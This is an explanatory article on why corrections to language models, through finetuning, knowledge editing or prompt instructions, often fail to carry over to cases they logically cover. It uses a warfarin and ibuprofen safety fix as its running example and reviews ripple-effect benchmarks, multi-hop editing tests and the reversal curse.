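# Why narrow patches to language models miss cases they logically cover

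## What a patch is and which cases it should cover

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picking one. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers in most current systems. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the training text more probable.

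A *patch* is a change to a trained model meant to correct one observed failure. Developers often make the patch using the same example that exposed the failure. The wording or scenario they apply it to is the *patched case*. Developers usually want the model to follow an *intended rule*, a general statement or norm that covers more than this one case. An *entailed case* is any case that follows from the rule, alone or together with other information the model has learned. *Carry-over* is the share of the improvement on the patched case that also appears on entailed cases. *Over-reach* is unwanted change on cases outside the rule.

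The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where a rule about drug interactions, for example, might be stored in one table that every screen of the program uses. A programmer can fix the rule on every screen by correcting that table, but a language model has no such table to correct.

### How a model holds what it learned

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Text enters as a list of vectors, one per token, and each layer adds something to every vector. Part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The other part, the feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately, and much of a model's factual knowledge seems to sit there. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out the usual reading of its arithmetic. Without the constant terms, the output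 for an input vector x is

FF(x) = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each kᵢ is a "key", a pattern that x may match well or badly. The function φ suppresses weak matches. Each vᵢ is a "value", the vector that the layer contributes when x matches the key. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), when the signal for the Golden Gate Bridge is strong enough to pass φ, the second set of weights adds facts associated with the bridge. Researchers have probed and edited these layers, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) counts that work as strong evidence that the layers store facts.

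Retrieving a single fact can involve several layers of a model, though, rather than one slot. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and tested which layers had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". They gave the remaining layers values from a matching prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. In two open models of eight billion parameters, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that was enough on its own.

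Models also have more than one route to facts learned through further training. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four models on invented film casts, then swapped the new weights into the original model at chosen positions in a sentence. Swapping them in at the first name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the trained model's performance, while swapping them in everywhere else left accuracy near zero. The model thus recalls a new fact partly by adding information to its representation of the name as it processes it, and partly by looking the fact up just before the answer. Both routes start from a name in the prompt, which is some reason to expect the model to have trouble with questions that never mention the name.

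### Ways to change the behavior

*Finetuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller set of examples. For a prompt x and a desired answer y, it moves the weights θ in the direction that lowers −log p(y | x; θ), which makes y more probable after x. No other prompt appears in that formula. The effect on the model's other answers depends on which weights moved and what else uses them.

*Knowledge editing* methods change one or a few facts without general retraining. They treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). Some directly alter chosen feed-forward layers, based on the view that these layers act as key-value memories. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) points out that in practice an edit replaces one output with another for one prompt. An edit often takes no more than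 20 to 40 small training steps.

An instruction *in context* is text in the prompt. It doesn't change the weights, so its effect lasts only while the text is there. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Several of the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention the creatures.

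There are intermediate forms. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train a short prefix of 50 artificial tokens and place it in front of the user's text while the model's own weights stay frozen. For the model Llama-2-7B this adds 0.003% to the number of parameters. Their motive is practical: vendors typically bring out major versions once or twice a year, and customers need fixes in between. (Their prefix learns from many prompts at once, with a safer model as the teacher, so it is a much broader patch than a correction of one failure.)

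How well a patch carries over to other cases depends on whether it is put in the prompt or trained into the model. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that a model usually inferred more from information in its prompt than from the same information in its finetuning data.

### The running example: ibuprofen and warfarin

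Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ibuprofen is a painkiller available without a prescription. Warfarin alone can cause fatal bleeding, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of bleeding. The study *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 British patients on anticoagulants alone with 3,177 matched patients who were also prescribed an NSAID (nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug), the class that includes ibuprofen. The rate of major bleeding was 2.77 times as high in the second group. In *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*, Britain's National Health Service tells patients not to take ibuprofen with warfarin unless a doctor has said it is OK. It considers paracetamol safe at the lowest dose that controls the pain.

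Suppose a user asks an assistant, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?", and the assistant approves. The developer finetunes the model on this question with a corrected answer that says not to take ibuprofen without a doctor's agreement and suggests paracetamol. The assistant now answers the question correctly. But the developer intends the NHS's rule to apply to everything the assistant does, so it should not approve, recommend or supply the combination.

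C(a, b) stands for "nobody should take a together with b without a doctor's approval", and q stands for the patched question. The rule gives C(warfarin, ibuprofen). The table lists five entailed cases and, in the last row, a neighboring case that the patch should not affect.

| Case | Example | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is ibuprofen all right for a sore head if I'm on warfarin?" | q′ means the same as q ⇒ answer(q′) = answer(q) |
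| Brand names | "I'm on Coumadin. Can I take Advil?" | Coumadin = warfarin, Advil = ibuprofen ⇒ C(Coumadin, Advil) |
| Reversed order | "I take ibuprofen every day and start warfarin tomorrow. Is that fine?" | C(warfarin, ibuprofen) ⇒ C(ibuprofen, warfarin) |
| Two steps | "I'm on a blood thinner for my mechanical heart valve. What can I take for a headache?" | user's blood thinner t = warfarin ⇒ C(t, ibuprofen) |
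| Agent | A software agent fills a pharmacy order for ibuprofen; the patient's record lists warfarin and no doctor's approval | warfarin ∈ record, ibuprofen ∈ order ⇒ hold the order |
| Neighbor | A healthy adult on no other medicine asks about ibuprofen for a headache | no drug a in use with C(a, ibuprofen) ⇒ answer after patch = answer before |

Several of these cases depend on a fact that the patch does not supply. The brand-name case works only if the model connects Advil with ibuprofen, as Cleveland Clinic does in its list of brand names, and Coumadin with warfarin, as the drug reference PDR does. The reversed case needs no extra fact, only the recognition that "together with" applies in both directions. The patch trains the model on one direction, though medical writing tends to cover both. For example, the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, which is about ibuprofen, mentions warfarin.

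The two-step case is harder because neither drug appears in the question. The model has to infer from the mechanical valve that the user takes warfarin, and then advise against ibuprofen, which nobody has suggested. Warfarin is the only anticoagulant indicated for mechanical valves, according to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, and *Prosthetic Heart Valves* explains that the newer drugs dabigatran and apixaban failed in trials to prevent clots on them. If the user says only "a heart valve", warfarin is likely but no longer certain. Advising against ibuprofen would still be sensible, because NSAID use roughly doubled gastrointestinal bleeding in a Danish cohort of 51,794 patients on anticoagulants, reviewed in *Prevention of Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Patients Receiving Direct Oral Anticoagulants*. But that advice would rest on a rule about blood thinners in general,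 so a developer who counts the case as entailed should say which rule they mean.

In the agent case, the wrong output is an action. This case counts as entailed only because the intended rule mentions supplying the drug. An agent that silently shipped the ibuprofen would not violate a rule that covered only what the assistant may say.

Most of the other types have counterparts in the tests for edited facts in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines the *ripple effect* of an edit as the set of facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. This set may be small or very large. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city change too. The tests include symmetric relations, aliases and compositions of two facts, and go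 no further than two steps from the edited fact. They also check that the edit leaves other facts unchanged. If an edit adds ibuprofen to the drugs to avoid with warfarin, aspirin must remain among them, and the reasons doctors prescribe warfarin should not change.

### Entailment and closure

A set of statements K *entails* a statement p, written K ⊨ p, if no possible situation makes everything in K true and p false. The rule about warfarin and ibuprofen entails something about Advil only when combined with the statement "Advil is ibuprofen." The *deductive closure* of K is the set of everything K entails, written B(K) = {p : K ⊨ p} in a notation close to that of *EVEDIT* (2024), a work on knowledge editing. A set is *closed under entailment* if it contains everything it entails.

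If a model's knowledge were closed, meaning that it included everything it entails, and stayed closed through every update, each update would automatically carry over to the facts it entails. *EVEDIT* assumes closure to make its mathematics work, but acknowledges that it may hold only approximately in real models. A full closure is infinite and can't be listed, so the method uses whatever a capable language model can deduce from the facts in its prompt. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) instead trains models toward closure, using only one layer of implications that the models work out themselves.

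Strict entailment also leaves out many inferences that a sensible person would make. Learning that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate changes the chance that it is venomous, but Hase and colleagues note that even experts might disagree about how much. The user with an unspecified heart valve is a similar case. A fair test of a patch will exclude such cases or score them separately.

### From example to rule, and from rule to case

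A patch on one example can fall short in two quite different places. The *inductive gap* lies between the trained example and the intended rule. The corrected answer about warfarin and ibuprofen fits many rules:

- Warn when this exact sentence appears.
- Warn when the words "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" appear together.
- Warn about warfarin with any NSAID.
- Warn about warfarin with any painkiller.
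- Warn everybody off ibuprofen.

Some of these are too narrow, and the last two over-reach, since they would steer people away from paracetamol or alarm the healthy adult. Nothing in the training example rules them out, although the model's earlier training will make some of them more likely than others. The medical sources also differ. The US prescribing label, RemedyRepack's *Warfarin Sodium tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2026), lists thirteen NSAIDs that can raise the bleeding risk and recommends close monitoring of patients who take one with warfarin, whereas the NHS tells patients to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees. An assistant for hospital pharmacists might reasonably follow the label. Whether a question about naproxen, another drug on that list, is an entailed case therefore depends on what the developer intended, which a single question and answer does not settle. Hase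 and colleagues argue that model editing in general has this problem, because a single input-output pair comes without a source, a conversation or agreed definitions, which leaves the intended update underdefined.

The goblins show a model extending what it learned to cases the training wasn't meant to cover. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was playing a "Nerdy" personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality.

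The *deductive gap* is the gap between having a rule and applying it to the cases it covers. Even if training put exactly the right rule into the weights, the model would still have to apply it to Coumadin, to the reversed order, and to the patient with the valve. Hase and colleagues ask why a few training steps that make one answer more probable should rationally revise everything connected with it. They doubt that this happens, because models learn to predict text from a fixed body of data, which never requires them to revise older knowledge in light of something new. But they also note that models sometimes learn more from data that has proved informative than from noise, so models may already have some ability to weigh evidence.

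Experiments on facts mostly test the deductive gap, because the training text states the fact outright and leaves little to guess. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the *reversal curse*, in which models trained on "A is B" fail on questions that ask for A given B. They manage the same inference when "A is B" is in the prompt, so they can make the deduction but do not make it from what they stored in training. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that letting a model reason before it answers helps only partly with strict reversals.

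Tests of safety training mix inductive and deductive gaps. The training data often consists of requests paired with the desired refusals or answers, and it may never state the rule behind them. When the trained model fails on a new request, it may have learned a narrower rule than the developer intended, or it may have learned the right rule and not applied it. The failure looks the same in both cases, but one way to separate them is to train a second copy of the model on the rule itself, stated in general terms. If that copy handles Coumadin and the pharmacy order but the copy trained on the single question does not, the gap was probably inductive. If both fail, and the model can identify Coumadin as warfarin, a deductive gap is more likely.

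## Benchmarks of edited models: do related facts change too?

Facts are convenient for testing whether an edit carries over to related cases. Public databases such as Wikidata list millions of them, so a researcher can change one fact in a model, use the database to find which other facts should change with it, and ask the model about those. Most of this work uses models of one to twenty billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the editing methods than about how today's largest models would respond to a patch.

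### How the editors change the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single feed-forward layer. Suppose the edit is that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. As the model processes "Lionel Messi", the layer computes a key vector k, multiplies it by a weight matrix W and passes on the result, Wk. ROME first searches for a vector v that would make the model answer "Inter Miami" if the layer passed on v instead. It then changes the matrix:

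W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying the edited matrix W′ by the key k now gives exactly v. For another key k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk)(uᵀk′), and ROME chooses u to keep that shift small for keys common in ordinary text. The calculation doesn't include the league Messi now plays in or the country he now lives in, so if the model's answers about those change correctly, that is a side effect.

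MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. MEND instead uses a second network, trained in advance, to convert the weight change that ordinary finetuning would make for the new fact into a more local one.

Before 2023, the usual tests checked whether an edited model gave the new answer, whether it still did so when the question was reworded, and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. An editing method could do well on all of these without updating any facts that follow from the edit.

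### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from their definition of ripple effects. The paper's data tables list 4,000 edits (the abstract gives 5,000): 2,000 facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages were among the most viewed. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the six criteria apply to it as follows.

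| Criterion | Question after the edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince, because the relation is symmetric |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded the label |
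| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No change |

The first four criteria measure carry-over and the last two measure over-reach.

Two filters remove failures with other causes. An edit counts only if the model gives the new answer when asked directly, and a test question counts only if the model could already state the facts it draws on. For GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the filters left about 800 of the 2,000 recent edits and a third of their questions.

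Even after this filtering, the three editors averaged only 38% to 66% across the criteria, depending on the model and the set of edits. These averages make the editors look somewhat better than they are. For example, MEMIT averaged 49.6% on GPT-2 for popular subjects, with 100% on both aliasing and preservation but 6.7% on logical generalization. Aliasing was easy in every test, with no score below 86.8%.

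The popularity of the edited subject made a large difference. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject requires updating more related facts. If users mostly report failures on common topics, the lower figure may be more relevant to patches.

No editor was best at everything. On GPT-2, MEND scored higher than ROME on logical generalization (39.1% vs. 26.5%) but lower on the second kind of compositionality (13.6% vs. 37.7%). An editor can therefore do well on one kind of entailed case and badly on another, which a single score for how well edits carry over would not show.

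Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME. Each model kept its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of its failures. In the rest, it either declined to answer, with text such as "unknown" or "a mystery", or produced a wrong name or unrelated text. So the edits often affected related facts but didn't update them correctly. A developer who checks only that the old answer has disappeared would count these failures as fixed.

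### MQuAKE

The MQuAKE benchmark (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts. One of its questions is "In which city are the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator?" An unedited model can answer in three steps: Andrew Stanton created the film character WALL-E, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville. Two edits then change WALL-E's creator to James Watt and the location of the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The model already has the connecting fact, that Watt's employer was the University of Glasgow, so its answer should now be Beijing.

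The main test has 3,000 such questions, each with two to four steps and up to four edits. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall one by one. They worded each question in three ways and counted it as correct if the model answered any version correctly. The table shows the results for GPT-J.

| Editor | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions answered | With chain of thought |
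|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEMIT scored only 7.0%, even though the edited model could recall every fact in the chain for 91.3% of the questions, so missing facts do not explain the low score. Chain of thought helped, most of all with ROME. Once the model has written down "James Watt", the next step is an ordinary question about him. Even with chain of thought, ROME reached only half the score of the unedited model.

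But part of the drop from 40.5% to 7.0% may come from losing a shortcut. Text on the internet connects WALL-E with Pixar and Emeryville, so the unedited model may answer some questions without going through the steps. No such text connects WALL-E with Beijing, so the edited model can't use this shortcut. The 7.0% is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

A second set of questions uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as Rishi Sunak replacing Boris Johnson as head of the British government. Models edited with ROME and MEMIT both recalled every edited fact, but each answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 34.3% before editing. MEND did much better with chain of thought, at 38.2%, compared with 46.8% for the unedited model. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND works particularly well on certain relations, such as heads of state.

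### Newer editors

Editors have since become better at leaving other facts alone, but only slightly better at changing the related facts that should change too. AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, restricts each weight change to directions that don't affect the keys of a sample of facts it is meant to preserve. *SUIT* (2025) compares the two on 100 of RippleEdits' popular edits. AlphaEdit scored 100% on preservation, against MEMIT's 7.4%, but 21.0% on logical generalization, against MEMIT's 18.8%. Both scored zero on the second kind of compositionality, as did the paper's own new editor.

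Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, found similar levels of logical generalization, between 16.5% and 23.7%, for four editing methods on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also checked whether a model might reason correctly but fail a question because its connecting fact, such as which city a university is in, differed from Wikidata's. Removing the questions whose connecting facts the model didn't have only raised one editor's score on Llama-3-8B from 19.3% to 19.5%.

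Over-reach also remains common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects for five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so, and the edited models lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. (The 62.5% is a different measure from logical generalization, so it does not contradict the scores near 20%.)

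A recent benchmark built on logical rules adds only limited evidence. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used a program to find rules in a database and a language model to write questions from them. On F1, a measure of word overlap, finetuned GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the related ones. The gap is large, but a score of 24.6 means that many of the edits hardly worked. Another method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on related ones. Edits that hardly worked can't explain much of the 14.3, so some of the related questions probably test facts the model learned before the edit. One sample question, for example, asks only for Carl Sagan's occupation.

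### Old facts that remain deducible

The tests described so far measure whether new consequences appear. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) tested instead whether the old fact still follows from what the model retains. They used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. The edit passed the standard test, which requires the model to name the new school when asked directly. But a user can also ask for Harry's house, Gryffindor, and then for the school Gryffindor belongs to. Of 100 chains of one to five questions leading from Harry to Hogwarts, 80 still led to Hogwarts after the edit.

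Their score, indirect fact recovery, measures how much of each chain survives the edit. They estimate the probability that the model gives its original answer to each question in a chain, multiply these probabilities, and divide the product after the edit by the product before it. The overall score averages these ratios, giving a chain of n questions a weight of 1/√n, so shorter chains count more. A score of 1 means that the old fact is as easy to recover as before. The Harry Potter edit scored 0.78.

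Across the full benchmark of 1,406 chains, AlphaEdit scored 0.51 on Llama-3-8B and ROME scored 0.13, where lower is better. Some of ROME's apparent advantage probably comes from damage to other facts, because a chain also breaks if the edit damages one of its links. On a separate score for retaining the surrounding facts, ROME reached 0.69 and AlphaEdit 0.89.

The idea for this test came from machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, for instance because it is private or dangerous. Deduction matters even more there, because removing the fact that a patient has HIV achieves little if the model can still list her antiretroviral drugs. Baser and colleagues replaced facts instead of deleting them, so their results are only indirect evidence about unlearning. Still, the results suggest that a test of unlearning should include questions about facts that imply the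 removed one.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of thought by default, which creates more ways for an edit to fail. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited models that take both images and text. One of them, Vision-R1, has learned to put its reasoning and its answer between fixed markers. After it was finetuned on an edit, none of its outputs had a valid format.

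Stating the new fact in the prompt preserved the format in 85.5% of outputs, but the model often rejected the fact in its reasoning. In one example, the model received a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, and an edit that changed the institution to Brasenose College, Oxford. It identified the building, pointed out the contradiction and gave the old answer. The researchers counted a success only if the model gave the new answer and its reasoning relied on the edit. With a new photograph of the same subject, the model succeeded in 57.2% of cases when the image was compatible with the edit and in 10.8% when it was not.

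Another editor, GRACE, stores each edit in a lookup table keyed to the input. On Qwen2.5-VL, a model without built-in reasoning, it succeeded on 91.2% of the original questions but only 0.2% of reworded ones.

A common way of scoring edits misses most of these problems. It supplies the correct answer in the input and checks whether the model predicts each token of that answer, so the model never writes its own reasoning. Nearly every method scored close to perfect on this test. Anyone testing a patch on a reasoning model should let it generate freely and read the reasoning along with the answer.

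### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues placed it before each question, introduced by "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. For popular subjects, logical generalization rose from 22.0% to 57.2% and relation specificity from 20.6% to 78.0%, so the model updated more of the related facts without altering more of those that should have stayed the same. With the same method, GPT-3, a much larger model, reached only 31.0% on the logical generalization test, partly because it often declined to answer.

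A developer with thousands of corrections can't put all of them in every prompt. Zhong and colleagues propose MeLLo, which keeps the corrections in an external memory and looks up the relevant ones. It prompts the model to break a question into smaller ones. For each one, the model drafts an answer, and a search program retrieves the stored correction closest to the question. The model then checks whether that correction contradicts its draft, revises the draft if so, and moves on to the next question.

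With a single set of edits in memory, MeLLo raised GPT-J's score on the WALL-E type of question to 38.9%, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT, both with written-out steps. This almost exactly matched the unedited model's score on the original facts. With the edits from all 3,000 questions stored, MeLLo's score fell to 14.2% on GPT-J and from 52.1% to 30.9% on the stronger GPT-3.5. On the real changes, GPT-3.5 still answered 85.5% of questions correctly with every edit in memory. As the memory grows, finding the right edit becomes the hard part. A safety patch stored this way would have the same problem, because a search for "blood thinner" and "headache" would have to return the correction about warfarin and ibuprofen.

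Other methods still change the model's weights but also edit the facts that follow from each edit. Dong and colleagues mine Wikidata for rules such as "a person's mother is the spouse of the person's father", and keep those the language model labels as generally true. When an edit gives Alice a new father, their method, ChainEdit, prompts the model for the name of his spouse and adds a second edit that makes her Alice's mother. Combining ChainEdit with MEMIT on Llama-3-8B raised logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. The share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT has trouble with several edits to one subject, but a modified version of MEMIT brought it back up to 98.2%.

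ChainEdit improves scores by working out entailed facts in advance and patching them too, using rules chosen for the relations that RippleEdits covers, so its gain is not strictly carry-over. On the two compositionality criteria combined, the score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. Supplying the connecting fact in the prompt helped much more on these criteria, raising the score from 33.2% to 68.4% with the modified MEMIT and no extra edits. The edited model could use the new fact fairly well when the prompt contained the other fact needed for the deduction.

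Two methods from 2026 try to control how far an edit spreads. Huang, Liu and colleagues plan the edits to a group of related facts together, with a penalty for changes likely to disturb facts that should stay the same. Their method also rejects an edit if the plan looks likely to fail, which happened for 3.7% of requests on Llama-3-8B. It scored 72.1% on logical generalization on that model, compared with 63.1% for the best competitor, which was also given the related facts. In *EchoEdit*, Shi, Huang and colleagues combine a graph of the facts an edit might affect with generated rules that limit its spread. They also train a planner for the reasoning steps on another model's chains of thought. They report better results than mainstream methods on MQuAKE and RippleEdits.

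For reasoning models, Huang, Wang and colleagues retrieve the edit, as MeLLo does, and also train the model to use it. Their system, CRANE, succeeded in 96.9% of the cases where image and edit conflict. On multi-hop questions of this kind, its reasoning used the new fact 96.9% of the time, but only 40.8% of its final answers were right. The training also made the model apply edits somewhat too readily. When the image showed something unrelated to the edit, the edit still affected about a third of the outputs.

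### What does a false fact entail?

All these scores depend on someone knowing what should follow from an edit, and Hase and colleagues object that this is often undetermined. If a reliable source reports that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers study such cases as part of *belief revision*, which asks how a rational agent should change its beliefs in light of new information. One classical answer is to give up the beliefs that explain the least, and another, from David Lewis, is to look for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but neither reliably gives a single result.

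The WALL-E example has this problem. If James Watt created WALL-E, one could conclude that he still worked for the University of Glasgow, which makes the answer Beijing, or that he must have worked for Pixar, which makes it Emeryville again. MQuAKE counts only Beijing as correct, under the assumption that all unedited facts stay true.

RippleEdits makes similar choices, and its published examples are not fully consistent. Under relation specificity, Prince's mother should stay the same after he gains a sibling, Carminowe. But Cohen and colleagues also give a logical rule that siblings share a mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's mother too. Dong and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with fathers. If A and B become siblings, B's father may have adopted A, or A's father may have adopted B. ChainEdit can store both versions of the rule, which leaves the choice to the user.

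Rules that a program finds in data can be even weaker. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues change the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and expect her husband's nationality to change too, because spouses "typically" share citizenship, though this pattern has many exceptions. When Vision-R1 rejected the claim that a Mexican library was an Oxford college, its response was arguably better supported by the evidence than the one the test expected.

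The objection holds for many individual test questions, but it explains much less of the overall failure. Some tests have only one reasonable answer, such as those on Prince's full name or the symmetry of "sibling". The real changes in MQuAKE also have definite consequences, such as who the prime minister's wife is once Rishi Sunak takes office, yet models edited with MEMIT answered 0.3% of the multi-hop questions about these changes correctly. Declining to answer may be reasonable when a question has no determinate answer, but 34.5% to 42% of the sampled failures after ROME edits were wrong names or unrelated text, which no theory of belief revision would justify.

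Hase and colleagues also built a test that avoids the objection. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, from scratch on sentences about an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects their probable occupation. Because the researchers had defined these dependencies, they could fit a statistical model to the same sentences and calculate how probable each occupation should be after an edit. They then finetuned the language model on single new facts. When an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the edited model always gave the new fact if asked directly but gave the right related answer only 1% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that such a small model may lack relevant abilities that a larger one would have.

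Even this result doesn't show what is at fault. The editing method may be too local, or the model may be poor at staying consistent whatever method is used. Hase and colleagues add a third possibility, that a language model imitates the many people who wrote its training text and has no single set of beliefs to revise. An edit might then change what the model writes when it imitates one writer but not another.

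The objection applies less to patches like the one about warfarin than to most of these edits. Such patches replace a wrong answer with a right one and don't change the facts that connect the patched case to the others, such as Advil being ibuprofen. Most benchmark edits instead replace a true fact with a false one. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting a model's mistakes, so the near-perfect success rates on the edited facts themselves may overstate how well real corrections would work.

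## Finetuning experiments on reversed statements

In their main test of the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues used ordinary finetuning on facts about invented people. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts these facts, so the test avoided the question of what a false fact entails. On any theory of belief revision, if Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington.

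### Invented celebrities

GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers divided them into three groups of 30. In the training sentences, the name always came first in one group and the description always came first in another, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact in these two groups appeared in 30 paraphrases. The third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3 on all three groups and tested the first two with ten new wordings per fact. The table shows the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters.

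| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

A model that scores zero could still have learned something, if training made the correct name more probable but not the most probable. For facts trained with the name first, the researchers therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They tested 12 finetuned models of four sizes and found no statistically significant difference in any of them. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable than the random one.

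Other training settings, another model family (Llama) and a dataset of 40,000 documents instead of 3,600 made no difference. In one variant, which resembles a small patch, the researchers left Llama-7B's weights unchanged and trained only a prefix of artificial tokens, as Arif and colleagues do, on 30 wordings of a single fact. The model learned the fact in the trained order, but when it was tested in reverse, the correct description helped it no more than a description of someone else.

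When the statement was in the prompt, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, reversed it correctly at least 96.7% of the time. The larger versions scored 100%.

### Real parents and children

The second experiment used real people and no finetuning. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked it to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough to count as a success. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

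This is weaker evidence, mainly because the researchers did not know GPT-4's training data and so could not check whether a given fact had appeared in one order or both. The list of pairs also includes only those GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, which exaggerates the gap. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at identifying the parent than the child.

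Grosse and others, whose work Berglund and colleagues discuss, found independent evidence that order matters in a model's original training. They estimated how much individual training examples contributed to the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples in the same order as the prompt contributed far more than examples in the opposite order.

### Instructions that give the answer first

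The third experiment is the closest to a behavioral patch, because its training text consisted of instructions to the model. It used 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One dataset wrote each pair as "Answer [question] with [answer]", and the other put the answer first, as in "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]".

For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by the required answer, which showed the model how the instructions related to its behavior. The researchers then asked the remaining 100 questions, for which the model had seen only the instruction. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters gave the required answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first. Even those few correct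 answers were probably luck, since the models tended to reuse answers from training that suited the topic of the question. Training for 20 passes through the data did not help.

Guidance for an assistant often puts the response before the situation, as in "Suggest paracetamol when a patient on warfarin asks about a headache." This is the reverse of the order in use, where the assistant sees the situation first. If the result extends to such rules, a developer who finetunes on written guidance should at least include versions that begin with the situation.

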